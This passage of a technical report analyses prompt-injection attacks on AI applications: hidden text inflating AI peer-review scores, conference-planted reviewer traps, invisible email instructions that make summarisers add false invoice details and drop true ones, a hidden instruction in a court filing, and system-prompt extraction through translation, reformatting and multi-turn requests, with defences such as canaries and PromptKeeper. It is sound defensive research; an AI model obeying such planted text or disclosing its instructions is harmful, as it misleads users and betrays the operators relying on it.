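The 1,441-paper test also compared which topics the reviews praised and criticised. Write $P$ for the share of each topic in the ordinary reviews, $Q$ for its share in the attacked ones, and $M$ for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

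$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

and equals zero when the two distributions are the same. It was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses, so the attacked reviews discussed almost exactly the same mix of topics. The score rose anyway. An editor looking for signs of manipulation in the text would probably have found a normal review with a slightly kinder number attached. But the measure compares proportions, and a model that listed half as many weaknesses on every topic would also score zero. It therefore can't rule out that the reviews left some criticisms out.

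Keuper similarly found that the injections had little effect on the review's summary of the paper, even for models whose ratings collapsed.

Planted text can also fail because it never reaches the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid text at the end of the conclusions of rejected papers. One of the review systems it tested cuts long papers short and usually dropped the conclusion, so the experimenters had to add the hidden text to that system's input by hand. The rejected papers also scored above the borderline before any manipulation, so a high score alone is weak evidence of an attack. They may have scored well because their authors had improved them between the rejection and posting them online.

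### When the conference plants the text

Conference organisers have since used the same technique on reviewers. The machine-learning conference ICML banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. The organisers hid instructions in all the submitted papers to catch reviewers who uploaded them to a chatbot despite the ban.

ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because the 398 reviewers who had submitted them broke the rules. That was about 2% of the 24,661 submissions reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay that calls the exercise absurd, says that 800 reviews were flagged and that the organisers checked each one by hand to avoid false accusations.

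Those reviews are strong evidence that hidden text in a PDF changes what chatbots write in ordinary use. Nobody set up the chatbots for an experiment, and the reviewers had good reason to hide that they used them. But we can't calculate an attack success rate from the number of flagged reviews, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot without being flagged. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the idea to homework, similarly notes that a student who retypes the question never passes the hidden text to the chatbot, so an answer without the watermark doesn't prove that the student avoided using one. The ICML result also doesn't show that authors could have raised their ratings in the same way. Asking for a planted phrase is a smaller request than asking for a better score, because the phrase doesn't conflict with anything the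 reviewer asked for.

The method can hurt innocent authors. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 papers telling models to use certain phrases. Sören Auer, a reviewer who sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, saw the hidden text in one paper, assumed its authors had planted it, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding a hidden prompt in a second paper. When reviewers asked, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers, but others may have reacted as Auer did without asking.

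The phrases are ordinary academic prose that honest reviewers also use. Suppose two phrases each appear independently in one of every 500 honest reviews. Among 100,000 honest reviews, about 400 would contain at least one of them, but fewer than one on average would contain both. Real writing habits aren't independent, so more honest reviews would contain both, and organisers still need to check by hand. The phrases also stop working once people know them. The Scientist quotes another reviewer, Sara Atito, who found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her.

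### False email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the best-known email demonstration, which dates from July 2025. A researcher submitted it to 0DIN, a programme that collects vulnerabilities in AI systems. The researcher sent an email containing invisible text. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini added a warning that appeared to come from Google. It said that someone had compromised the recipient's password and gave a phone number to call. The demonstration shows that invisible text can add a false statement to a summary, but Figueroa doesn't report how often this succeeds.

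At the time, Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the trick in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Google now simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications both with and without each defence, as Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish reports a lower attack success rate but publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much Gemini has improved.

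A company's assistant can also behave differently from one app to another. The security firm Permiso tested Microsoft's Copilot on emails containing hidden instructions. In Outlook, Copilot usually ignored the instructions or refused to follow them, but in Teams it was more likely to produce a normal-looking summary that included the attacker's additions.

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, an experiment that also measured omissions. Gibney built a simple Outlook summariser on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it an email about an unpaid invoice and a supplier meeting. One version of the email contained hidden text with a different amount and date, and an instruction not to mention the original. A person reading that version saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009.

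Before the test, Gibney chose four outcomes to measure. All ten summaries of the clean email named a particular person and gave a deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the doctored email omitted both and gave the false date and an invoice of €46,200, more than five times the real amount, and none mentioned a contradiction.

The ten successes in ten runs are close to one result repeated ten times, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero. The test also used a single email and a summariser with no defences. Gibney acknowledges all of these limits. The experiment shows that the effect exists in a worst-case application, but it provides little evidence of how often it would occur in a commercial one.

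It also combined invisible text with an instruction, so it could not show which one caused the harm. Forcepoint's follow-up, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September, separated the two. The researchers forged a second message inside the email and placed it in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or in invisible text. They made each version with and without an instruction to the model, for a total of six emails.

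*AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the work, reports that over ten runs of each email, all 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, even when the forged message was visible and came with no instruction. The forged message had its own sender and a later date, so the model apparently took it for an update, as a hurried person might have. But when the email included an instruction, the summaries also omitted all four true facts the researchers tracked.

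By Liu and colleagues' definition, the versions without an instruction are forgeries, not prompt injections. The difference could matter a lot to an accounts clerk, who would phone the supplier if a summary gave both €8,650 and €46,200 but might pay if it gave only €46,200. In this experiment, a forgery was enough to add the false information, and the instruction ensured that the true information disappeared. Even without an instruction, the blank lines made half of the true information disappear in one version.

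Criminals have started to try this. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for people, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The instructions could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice email that contained an instruction for the summariser to add a fake request to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't give the size of the campaign, and the report doesn't show that the hidden text fooled anyone's assistant.

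### A court filing in Connecticut

On 13 August 2026, Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reported the first widely publicised American court case of this kind. Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, had filed a motion in Connecticut Superior Court. It included an instruction, in tiny white text, for any AI model reading it to produce output that agreed with the motion.

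A court employee noticed odd gaps in the document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Elliott said the hidden text was an audit of whether the court used AI, but Judge Walter Spader didn't accept this. Elliott kept hiding text in later filings after a warning, and the judge took away his right to file electronically, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

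The attempt did not affect the ruling, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings and the judge read the motion on paper before denying it. He still punished the attempt, comparing it to a private message to the court that the other side can neither see nor answer. He also pointed out that opposing lawyers might use AI tools to read the filing.

A Brazilian labour court did have software that could have read such an instruction. In May 2026, it fined two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000, for hiding text meant to make its AI go easy on their filing. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, a screening step caught the text before it reached the model, so this case doesn't show an effect on a verdict either.

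According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, the news site 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about hidden instructions, it said it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith.

One ruling can't show whether the hidden text had any effect without a clean version of the motion for comparison, since the motion may simply have been weak. ChatGPT's own account doesn't settle it, because in Paeng's earbud tests Opus also wrote that it would disregard the manipulation and then penalised the brand. If ChatGPT did count the hidden text against Elliott, the injection hurt his case. That may be fair to someone who plants text in his own motion, but it would be unfair to a scientist whose paper contains text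 planted by a conference.

### Checking for additions, omissions and shifted scores

To find added statements, an operator can run an entailment check on each sentence of the summary and flag those that the document doesn't support. The check has to use the version of the document that a person sees. In Gibney's test, the text that the model received contained the false amount, so a check against that text would have accepted it.

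One way to get the text a person sees is to turn the document into an image and read the text back from it, since Keuper found that image-based tools missed white and tiny text. Hidden text is also suspicious in itself. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes PhantomLint, a tool that treats any mismatch between versions of a document as a sign of hidden content and passes that content to an injection detector. These methods don't help against a visible forgery, such as a false amount, because it is part of what the person sees.

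Figueroa suggests a simpler check for email summaries, scanning them for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This would have caught the fake Gemini warning. It would also flag an accurate summary of a real security alert and would not help with the kettle recall.

To find an omission, the operator has to start from the document. They list its main points and count how many the summary covers. If the visible Corvo page has five main points (capacity, boiling time, price, guarantee and recall), the summary covers four, or 80%. That looks like a good summary. A weighted version gives each point $i$ a weight $w_i$ for its importance:

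$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the summary contains the point and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight of 10 for the recall and 1 for each of the others, coverage drops to 4/14, or 29%. Choosing weights is a matter of judgement, and for safety notices it is simpler to require that the summary mention them.

If a model lists the facts a summary should include, its input must not include the hidden line. Otherwise it may omit the recall from the list too, and the summary will score 100%. For some facts, the operator doesn't need a model. Ordinary code can search the visible page for the word "recall", or collect every amount and date in an email and check which are missing from the summary. In Gibney's test, this would have shown that the summary omitted the 21 August deadline. It could also help against the visible forgery, where every false statement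 passes the entailment check but the real invoice amount is missing. Gibney recommends cross-checking summaries against their source but doesn't report testing this, so its error rate on such emails is unknown.

A paired run can show whether the hidden line caused the omission. Suppose that the recall appears in 46 of 50 summaries when the operator cuts the hidden line and in 3 of 50 when it stays. The line is then almost certainly to blame. A single summary without the recall is weaker evidence, as a single Corvo pick was. If one recall page in a hundred contains such a line, the probability that a summary with no recall came from one of those pages is

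$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.94}{0.01 \times 0.94 + 0.99 \times 0.08} \approx 0.11$$

Most missing recall notices would then be accidental omissions. The shopper needs to know about the lid either way, so the operator should restore the notice first and look for the cause later.

Scores need the same comparison, and small shifts take many runs. Suppose that the difference in rating within a pair has a standard deviation of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.35-point rise from the 1,441-paper test at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about

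$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.35}\right)^2 = 64$$

pairs. It helps to test with documents that get middling scores, because a paper that already gets an 8 can't rise much. An operator who wants to know whether their own grader obeys planted text can also plant a hostile sentence, as Keuper did, and see whether the scores fall.

Changes of tone are harder to count. The operator can have people rate the attacked and clean versions blind, but this might not catch every attack. In the 1,441-paper test, raters might well have noticed nothing, because the scores went up while the wording of the reviews barely changed.

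Scores can shift even when a paper contains no suspect passage to remove. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science or adding an instruction, raised ratings on a 10-point scale by 1.31 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 on GPT 5.4 Mini. Both gains exceed the 0.35 points from the hidden request, although the models and papers differed. Rewording one abstract took about five minutes and cost a dollar. A scan for hidden text would find nothing in such a paper, and a paired run would need the original abstract, which only the author has.

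## System prompt disclosure: what leaks, to whom, and how a leak is recognised

A leaked system prompt is accurate, unlike a planted recommendation or a doctored summary, which works by misleading the reader. It is useful only to someone who doesn't already have it. For the kettle assistant, that might be a rival shop that wants to copy it, a journalist who wants to know which retailers pay a commission, or a curious shopper, and any of them can open the assistant and ask for the prompt.

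### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A model can follow its system prompt only if the prompt is part of the input from which it computes each reply. It also needs to be able to copy earlier text for ordinary tasks such as quoting a page or correcting an essay. Only a learned tendency to refuse keeps it from copying the system prompt too. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model, which then can't follow it.

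Developers often add a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions secret. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied why such sentences fail, using three small open models. They looked at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention that the reply pays to the secrecy instruction and $A_{\text{adv}}$ the average attention it pays to the attacker's request, then

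$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

is the secrecy instruction's share. This share was typically lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The difference begins small. The attacker's words match what the model is about to write slightly better than the secrecy instruction does, and the model then converts these match scores to weights with an exponential function. A score that is higher by 2 gets about seven times the weight.

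This explanation is plausible, but low attention to the secrecy instruction could also be a result of compliance rather than its cause. Yang and colleagues then built a defence that raises the instruction's share of attention, and it reduced leaks. But its training also rewarded refusals directly, so the result doesn't show whether the increased attention or the reward reduced the leaks.

### Copies, translations and reconstructions

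*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a disclosure as a leak if it is verbatim, near-verbatim or equivalent in meaning, even if the attacker collects it over several exchanges. A model might print the whole prompt or two sentences of it. It might also translate the prompt, or encode it by shifting every letter or putting a symbol between words. Whoever requested the translation or encoding can reverse it with very little loss.

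An attacker can also work out a prompt from ordinary answers. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, a model that reads many answers to normal questions and writes the prompt that probably produced them. The paper notes that this is stealthier than asking for the prompt, because the questions look like any other user's. According to *PTP* (2026), output2prompt needs about 64 answers, while PTP's own method needs one. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) used five, but its method does worse when the answers contain little information.

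Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *GPT, But Backwards*, which states that no existing method reliably recovers a model's input from its output text alone. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* scores a guess by how close its meaning is to that of the true prompt, so a guess can score well without containing a single original sentence.

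Reconstruction should work best for instructions that shape the answers. After asking enough questions about kettles, anyone could guess that the assistant has to be impartial and cite its pages. The list of retailers that pay a commission is harder to guess because the assistant never mentions it. But even a secret that a model doesn't use can affect its outputs. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which experimenters gave eight models a secret number. All eight refused every direct request for it, but decoders still found information about the number in the models' other outputs.

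None of this is prompt injection under Liu and colleagues' definition, because nobody gives the model an instruction that competes with the developer's. But it limits what a defence against injection can protect.

### Who reads the leaked prompt

A shopper who types an injection into the kettle assistant sees the result at once. If the injection fails, she can rephrase it and try again without penalty.

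Corvo's maker would gain nothing by planting the same request on page 4, because the leak would appear on some shopper's screen. It could simply open the assistant and type the request itself. For an application that anyone can use, planting a request for the system prompt is a slow way of doing something easy. (A saboteur who only wants shoppers to see the commission list is an exception.)

Indirect injection makes more sense when the attacker can't use the application but will receive its output. A researcher who submits a paper to a journal can't use the reviewer's chatbot, but the journal sends the researcher the review. If a company uses a model to answer email automatically, anyone who writes to it gets a reply. A website that publishes machine-written summaries shows them to everyone, including whoever planted the text. The attacker can also have the output sent to them, for instance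 through an image link that the chat window loads automatically.

These conditions are narrow, which may be why a search of the public web turned up only nine planted requests for a system prompt.

The output format also affects how much of the system prompt a single response can leak. The kettle assistant's "summary" field can hold the entire prompt, but a spam filter that returns one of two labels reveals at most one bit per message. An attacker would need a great many messages and a way to see how the filter labelled them.

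### The first extractions

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) ran the first well-known experiment in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and tried to make GPT-3 print them. Ordering the model to print its prompt worked 2.9% of the time. Asking for a spelling check instead raised the rate to 12.1%, and a small change of wording raised it to 23.6%. Making the model print a sentence of the attacker's choosing was easier and worked up to 58.6% of the time.

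In February 2023, the instructions for Microsoft's new Bing Chat became public, along with Sydney, the chatbot's name for itself. Learn Prompting, an online course, still uses Bing as its example of a real leak. Unlike Perez and Ribeiro, Bing's users had no copy of the true prompt to check their findings against.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured extraction on prompts they already knew. They gave 11 models hidden prompts from three collections and sent each model up to 105 differently worded requests per prompt, which cost less than a dollar even on GPT-4. An extraction counted as successful if their best guess at the prompt contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, the success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2. GPT-4 leaked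 86% of its prompts, although it marks the boundary between the developer's text and the user's. All these rates are for prompts that did not tell the model to keep them secret.

*PLeak* (2024) automated the search for requests that make an application reveal its system prompt. Its program optimises a request on a stand-in model that the attacker controls, then sends it to the real application. The request also makes the application return its prompt in an altered form, which the attacker converts back.

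Most other attacks rely on a few familiar methods. Some attackers, including Perez and Ribeiro, present the system prompt as text for a harmless task such as translation, correction or reformatting. Others claim authority, for example as an auditor, or imitate the markers of a system message. Some begin with small requests and work up to asking for the system prompt over several turns. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a multi-turn attack raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%.

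### Measurements on current applications and models

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They collected requests from public security forums and sent each one ten times. Of the applications tested, 1,064 (89%) leaked, and the rate on individual platforms ranged from 81% to 93.5%.

About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an instruction to keep them secret. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. That doesn't quite follow, because nobody saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, and all of those might have contained one. But suppose they did. About 553 leaking applications had the instruction, so the leak rate among applications with it would be

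$$\frac{553}{553 + 136} \approx 0.80$$

Even on the assumption most favourable to the instruction, four in five applications that used it leaked anyway.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested models instead of finished applications. They took all 363 text models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and gave each one a system prompt containing a random 16-character code. The prompt told the model never to reveal the code, even through poetry, riddles or translation. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 were unavailable or couldn't hold a text conversation.

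Asking for a French translation of the instructions extracted the code from 116 models, more than any other request. Asking for the instructions in simpler English extracted it from another 67. The agent tried French first and removed each model from the queue once it leaked the code, so it tried later techniques only on models that hadn't leaked it. The higher count for French therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are especially vulnerable to it.

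Several of the newest flagship models kept the code secret, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. Newer models were not always safer, however. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked it. In the last phase, only one more code leaked in about 2,700 conversations, mostly with models that had resisted so far. This is decent evidence that the remaining models are harder to break, though Serpa and colleagues stress that a failed attack proves only that this particular attack failed.

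The 89% and the 82% are shares of applications and models that leaked at least once, however many attempts failed first, so they are not attack success rates. This also explains how the eight models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* could refuse all 160 direct requests, since each received only 20, in five fixed wordings. At least two of those models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were also in the OpenRouter catalogue, and both leaked the code there. If a developer asks their own application for its prompt a few times and it refuses, that is only weak evidence that the prompt won't leak.

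Serpa and colleagues also caution that their code was a meaningless string. A model might be less likely to reveal a string if the prompt described it as the key to a database. The applications that Yang and colleagues tested held real secrets, and some of them leaked.

### Checking that a leaked prompt is real

A model can invent a convincing system prompt because its training data contains many examples. A person who asks a cooking assistant for its instructions will probably get sensible ones about recipes, whether or not the assistant has a system prompt.

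Zhang and colleagues compared extractions to judge whether they were genuine. If several different requests return the same text, the model is less likely to have invented it. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given what the other requests had produced. When this estimate exceeded 90%, the extraction was nearly always genuine on most of the models they tested.

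Zhang and colleagues then tried finished products, asking for the prompt in various languages and translating the answers back into English. Bing Chat revealed its instructions in Japanese but not in English, probably because a filter looked for the English wording. They compared the text extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with a version of the prompt that was already public, and found three sentences missing and one extra. But the extractions in different languages all showed the same differences, so they suspect that Anthropic had changed the prompt since the public version. If they are right, agreement between extractions was a better test of accuracy than comparison with the published text.

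Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. For other applications, they counted the output as a leak only if the same request produced consistent content in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was a leak. Consistent answers to one repeated request are weaker evidence than agreement between answers to different requests, because a model can generate the same false prompt ten times, particularly when the application's subject makes its prompt easy to guess.

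Agreement between answers can be misleading evidence of a leak, even when the requests differ. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to extract system prompts from 41 models and reported success on all of them. It counted an extraction as successful if the consistency score was at least 0.7, based on how similar in meaning the answers to repeated and varied requests were. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 29% contained detailed rules. Another 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

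A model with no hidden prompt could pass that test, because training leads models to describe themselves in these terms. The outputs of eleven of the 41 models even gave the wrong company as the developer, an error unlikely to appear in a genuine system prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement, not accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues' checks against known text are more convincing. The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI publishes for its Grok models. In experiments where the researchers had written the prompt themselves, consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. Consistency is therefore good evidence that the extracted text is accurate when a prompt certainly exists and says something specific, but poor evidence that a prompt exists.

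Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt. No model could have guessed the code, so if it appeared in an answer, it had to come from the system prompt.

### Recognising a leak in the output

An operator can recognise a leak more easily than an outsider can, because the operator knows the true prompt and can compare every reply with it before the user sees it.

The simplest detector is a canary string, a random marker that the operator puts in the system prompt and searches for in replies. A string of 16 letters and digits, drawn from a set of 62, has about $4.8 \times 10^{28}$ possible values, so a match is practically never a coincidence. One match is therefore enough to show a leak, whereas detecting product promotion took many paired runs because the assistant sometimes picks the Corvo without any injection.

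A canary can survive translation. In Serpa and colleagues' tests, models that translated their instructions into French copied the canary unchanged. But a canary catches only replies that include it. A model that prints two sentences from elsewhere in the prompt, or paraphrases all of it, may leave the canary out, and an encoded reply hides it. Several canaries in different places would catch more partial leaks. It's probably best not to tell the model that they are secret, because it may then omit them while revealing everything else.

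The operator can also measure how many of the prompt's own words appear in a reply. ROUGE-L recall, the measure behind Zhang and colleagues' 90% threshold, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $r$,

$$\text{recall}(p, r) = \frac{|\text{LCS}(p, r)|}{|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of words in the prompt. Suppose the kettle assistant's prompt contains these 20 words: "Compare the kettles impartially using only the five pages. Never mention the list of retailers that pay us a commission." Three replies would score as follows:

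| Reply | Words repeated in order | Recall | Reveals the commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have to compare the kettles impartially, using only the five pages on the list of sources." | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | No |
| "Some retailers pay us a commission." | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A complete German translation of the prompt | 0 of 20 | 0 | Yes |

The scores are in the wrong order. The first reply repeats the most words but discloses nothing the shop would mind a customer knowing. The translation reveals everything and scores zero, though it would score slightly higher if the prompt contained brand names, which stay the same in translation. Long replies also get inflated scores, because they contain many common words and some will match the prompt's order by chance.

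A stricter filter blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. It would block the first reply in the table and let the other two through. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter against their original requests, and it reduced successful extractions to zero on GPT-4 and two other models. They then changed the requests so that the model would alter its output, for example by putting a symbol between words. The largest Llama 2 leaked 68% to 80% of its prompts despite the filter, while Alpaca-7B leaked almost none because it couldn't follow the request. Such a filter therefore gets weaker as models get better at following instructions.

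Comparing meanings instead of words can help detect leaks that are paraphrased or translated. A program converts the prompt and the reply into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and computes their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same. The German translation would score high if the program handles both languages. But a good answer about kettles also resembles a prompt about kettles, so the operator has to choose between missing short leaks and blocking legitimate replies. Jiang and colleagues argue that neither word overlap nor similarity of meaning measures partial leaks well, partly because private information in a prompt is hard to define.

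### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, Jiang and colleagues' own system, asks whether a reply looks as if the model wrote it with the prompt or without. It measures how predictable the reply is to a model that has the prompt in front of it. For a reply with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, prompt $p$ and user's question $q$, the mean log-likelihood is

$$M = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l=1}^{n-1} \log \Pr[r_{l+1} \mid p, q, r_1, \dots, r_l]$$

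Text copied from the prompt is easy to predict, so it scores close to zero, while less predictable text scores lower. In advance, the operator collects replies generated with and without the prompt and fits a curve to each group's scores. The test then divides the height of the with-prompt curve at $M$ by the height of the without-prompt curve at $M$.

Suppose the scores of the kettle assistant's replies follow normal curves, averaging −0.4 with the prompt and −1.0 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. For a reply that scores −0.5, the ratio is

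$$\frac{e^{-(0.1)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}}{e^{-(0.5)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

The reply is about 20 times as likely under the first curve, so PromptKeeper would treat it as a leak.

The operator sets the cut-off by choosing what share of leaks the test may miss. Jiang and colleagues set this tolerance at 5% and call it a false-positive rate, because they count a leak declared safe as a false positive. The usual false-positive rate, the share of replies not derived from the prompt that are flagged as leaks, depends on how far the curves overlap. In the example, a 5% tolerance puts the cut-off at about −0.73 and flags about 9% of such replies.

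A more serious difficulty is that the group representing leaks consists of ordinary replies generated with the prompt, which depend on it because they follow its instructions. A cut-off that lets 5% of these replies through flags the other 95%. If customers' questions resemble the ones used to fit the curve, the test could flag most of the assistant's normal replies.

When PromptKeeper flags a reply, it generates a new one using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions, so an attacker can't easily tell that anything happened. Refusing would leak information, because an attacker could have the model repeat a guessed prompt, and a refusal would suggest that the guess was close. If the flag is a false alarm, though, the shopper gets an answer that ignores the shop's rules, including the one about JSON.

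Jiang and colleagues report that their system, PromptKeeper, protects prompts while keeping the model useful. Yang and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent test, in which a language model scored the quality of replies to harmless questions from 1 to 10. Three small models scored between 4.0 and 5.6 with PromptKeeper, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 when the developer only added defensive text to the prompt. PromptKeeper cut the leakage score to about half or less on two of the models. On Llama 3.1, its leakage score was 5.85, within the range for the added text, so the operator would have lost quality for little gain. Yang and colleagues attribute these results to the open-ended questions in their test, which made honest replies vary more than PromptKeeper is designed for.

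The method also requires the probability of every token in the reply, which operators often can't get from a closed model's API. Searching for a canary doesn't require these probabilities.

Checking the user's request instead of the reply doesn't clearly solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a general prompt injection detector, and it recognised only 38.3% of the requests in their collection. DataSentinel looks for attempts to take over the model's task, and many of the requests don't attempt that.

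### How much a leak matters

OWASP says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It attributes the harm from a leak to earlier design mistakes, such as putting a password in the prompt or relying on a language model to enforce a bank's transaction limit. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions without seeing its wording, by using the application and watching what it refuses.

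Yang and colleagues' leaked prompts show how often developers make the first mistake. About 1.6% of the prompts, from roughly 17 applications, contained access secrets such as API keys or private addresses. One application was a popular travel planner whose prompt included the developer's key to a mapping service, which a stranger could have used at the developer's expense. Another 2.9% of the prompts contained personal details, including home addresses. Following OWASP's advice would have prevented all of these leaks with almost no effort.

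Moving passwords out of the prompt does less for developers who consider the prompt itself valuable, because the instructions have to stay. Zhang and colleagues point out that many products are a publicly available model plus a prompt, and that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered contained enough of the application's logic to help someone clone it. It is less clear how much a copied prompt harms its owner, since a competitor might be able to rebuild a similar one from the application's ordinary answers.

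Developers also worry that a leak will expose their filters. Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as the first stage of a longer attack, because an attacker who reads the exceptions to a rule learns which one to claim. OWASP's entry includes a scenario in which someone extracts a prompt and then uses an injection to get round its restrictions. This doesn't contradict the entry's main point, because a filter that fails once people have read it offered little protection, although knowing the exact wording probably saves an attacker time. OWASP recommends enforcing important rules in separate software that doesn't rely on the model to follow them.

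Companies treat system prompt leaks differently. When Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they found, Alibaba and Baidu classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four platforms acknowledged the reports without assigning a severity. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt.

The kettle shop's prompt contains no password, and most of it wouldn't interest a competitor. The only sensitive item is the list of retailers that pay commission, which the shop would rather keep from its customers, though a shopper might reasonably think she was entitled to know. The assistant doesn't need the list to compare kettles, so deleting it from the prompt would at least stop the assistant from revealing it.

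## Format breaking: output of the wrong type, and valid output with the wrong content

A program reads the kettle assistant's reply before any person does. The shopper's app parses the JSON, displays the summary, puts a "buy" button next to the kettle named in "pick", and links to the pages listed in "sources". The developer wrote this code for replies with three fields, one of three brand names in "pick", and an English summary that fits on a phone screen. A spam filter's code is written for replies that are one of two labels.

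When a reply doesn't match these expectations, the code may crash, query the model again, use a default, or accept the reply anyway. Corvo's maker gains little from a crash, because it wants the button to show "Corvo" and that happens only if the code accepts the reply.

### Replies that do not parse

Suppose text on page 4 makes the assistant open with a greeting or leave out the final brace. The parser then returns an error instead of three fields. If the developer didn't handle that error, the app crashes and the shopper buys her kettle elsewhere. The Corvo doesn't get sold either, so this attack is more useful to a vandal or a rival shop than to a kettle maker.

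Many programs try again. A system for looking up nuclear plant data, described in *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025), repeats the operation automatically when the output breaks its schema, the machine-readable description of the fields and value types it needs. This often works if the model made a random slip. But if page 4 caused the failure, the retry normally sends the model page 4 again. If each attempt fails with probability $f$ and the program allows three retries, the expected number of calls is

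$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3$$

That is 1.05 calls when $f$ is 0.05 and 3.44 when it is 0.9. In the second case, the shop pays more than three times as much, and about two in three requests ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$) still get no usable reply.

A fallback can be worse than a crash. Some spam filters might deliver a message whenever they can't read the model's label, to avoid losing real mail. A spammer can then get a message through by making the model give any unreadable reply, without having to make it write "not spam".

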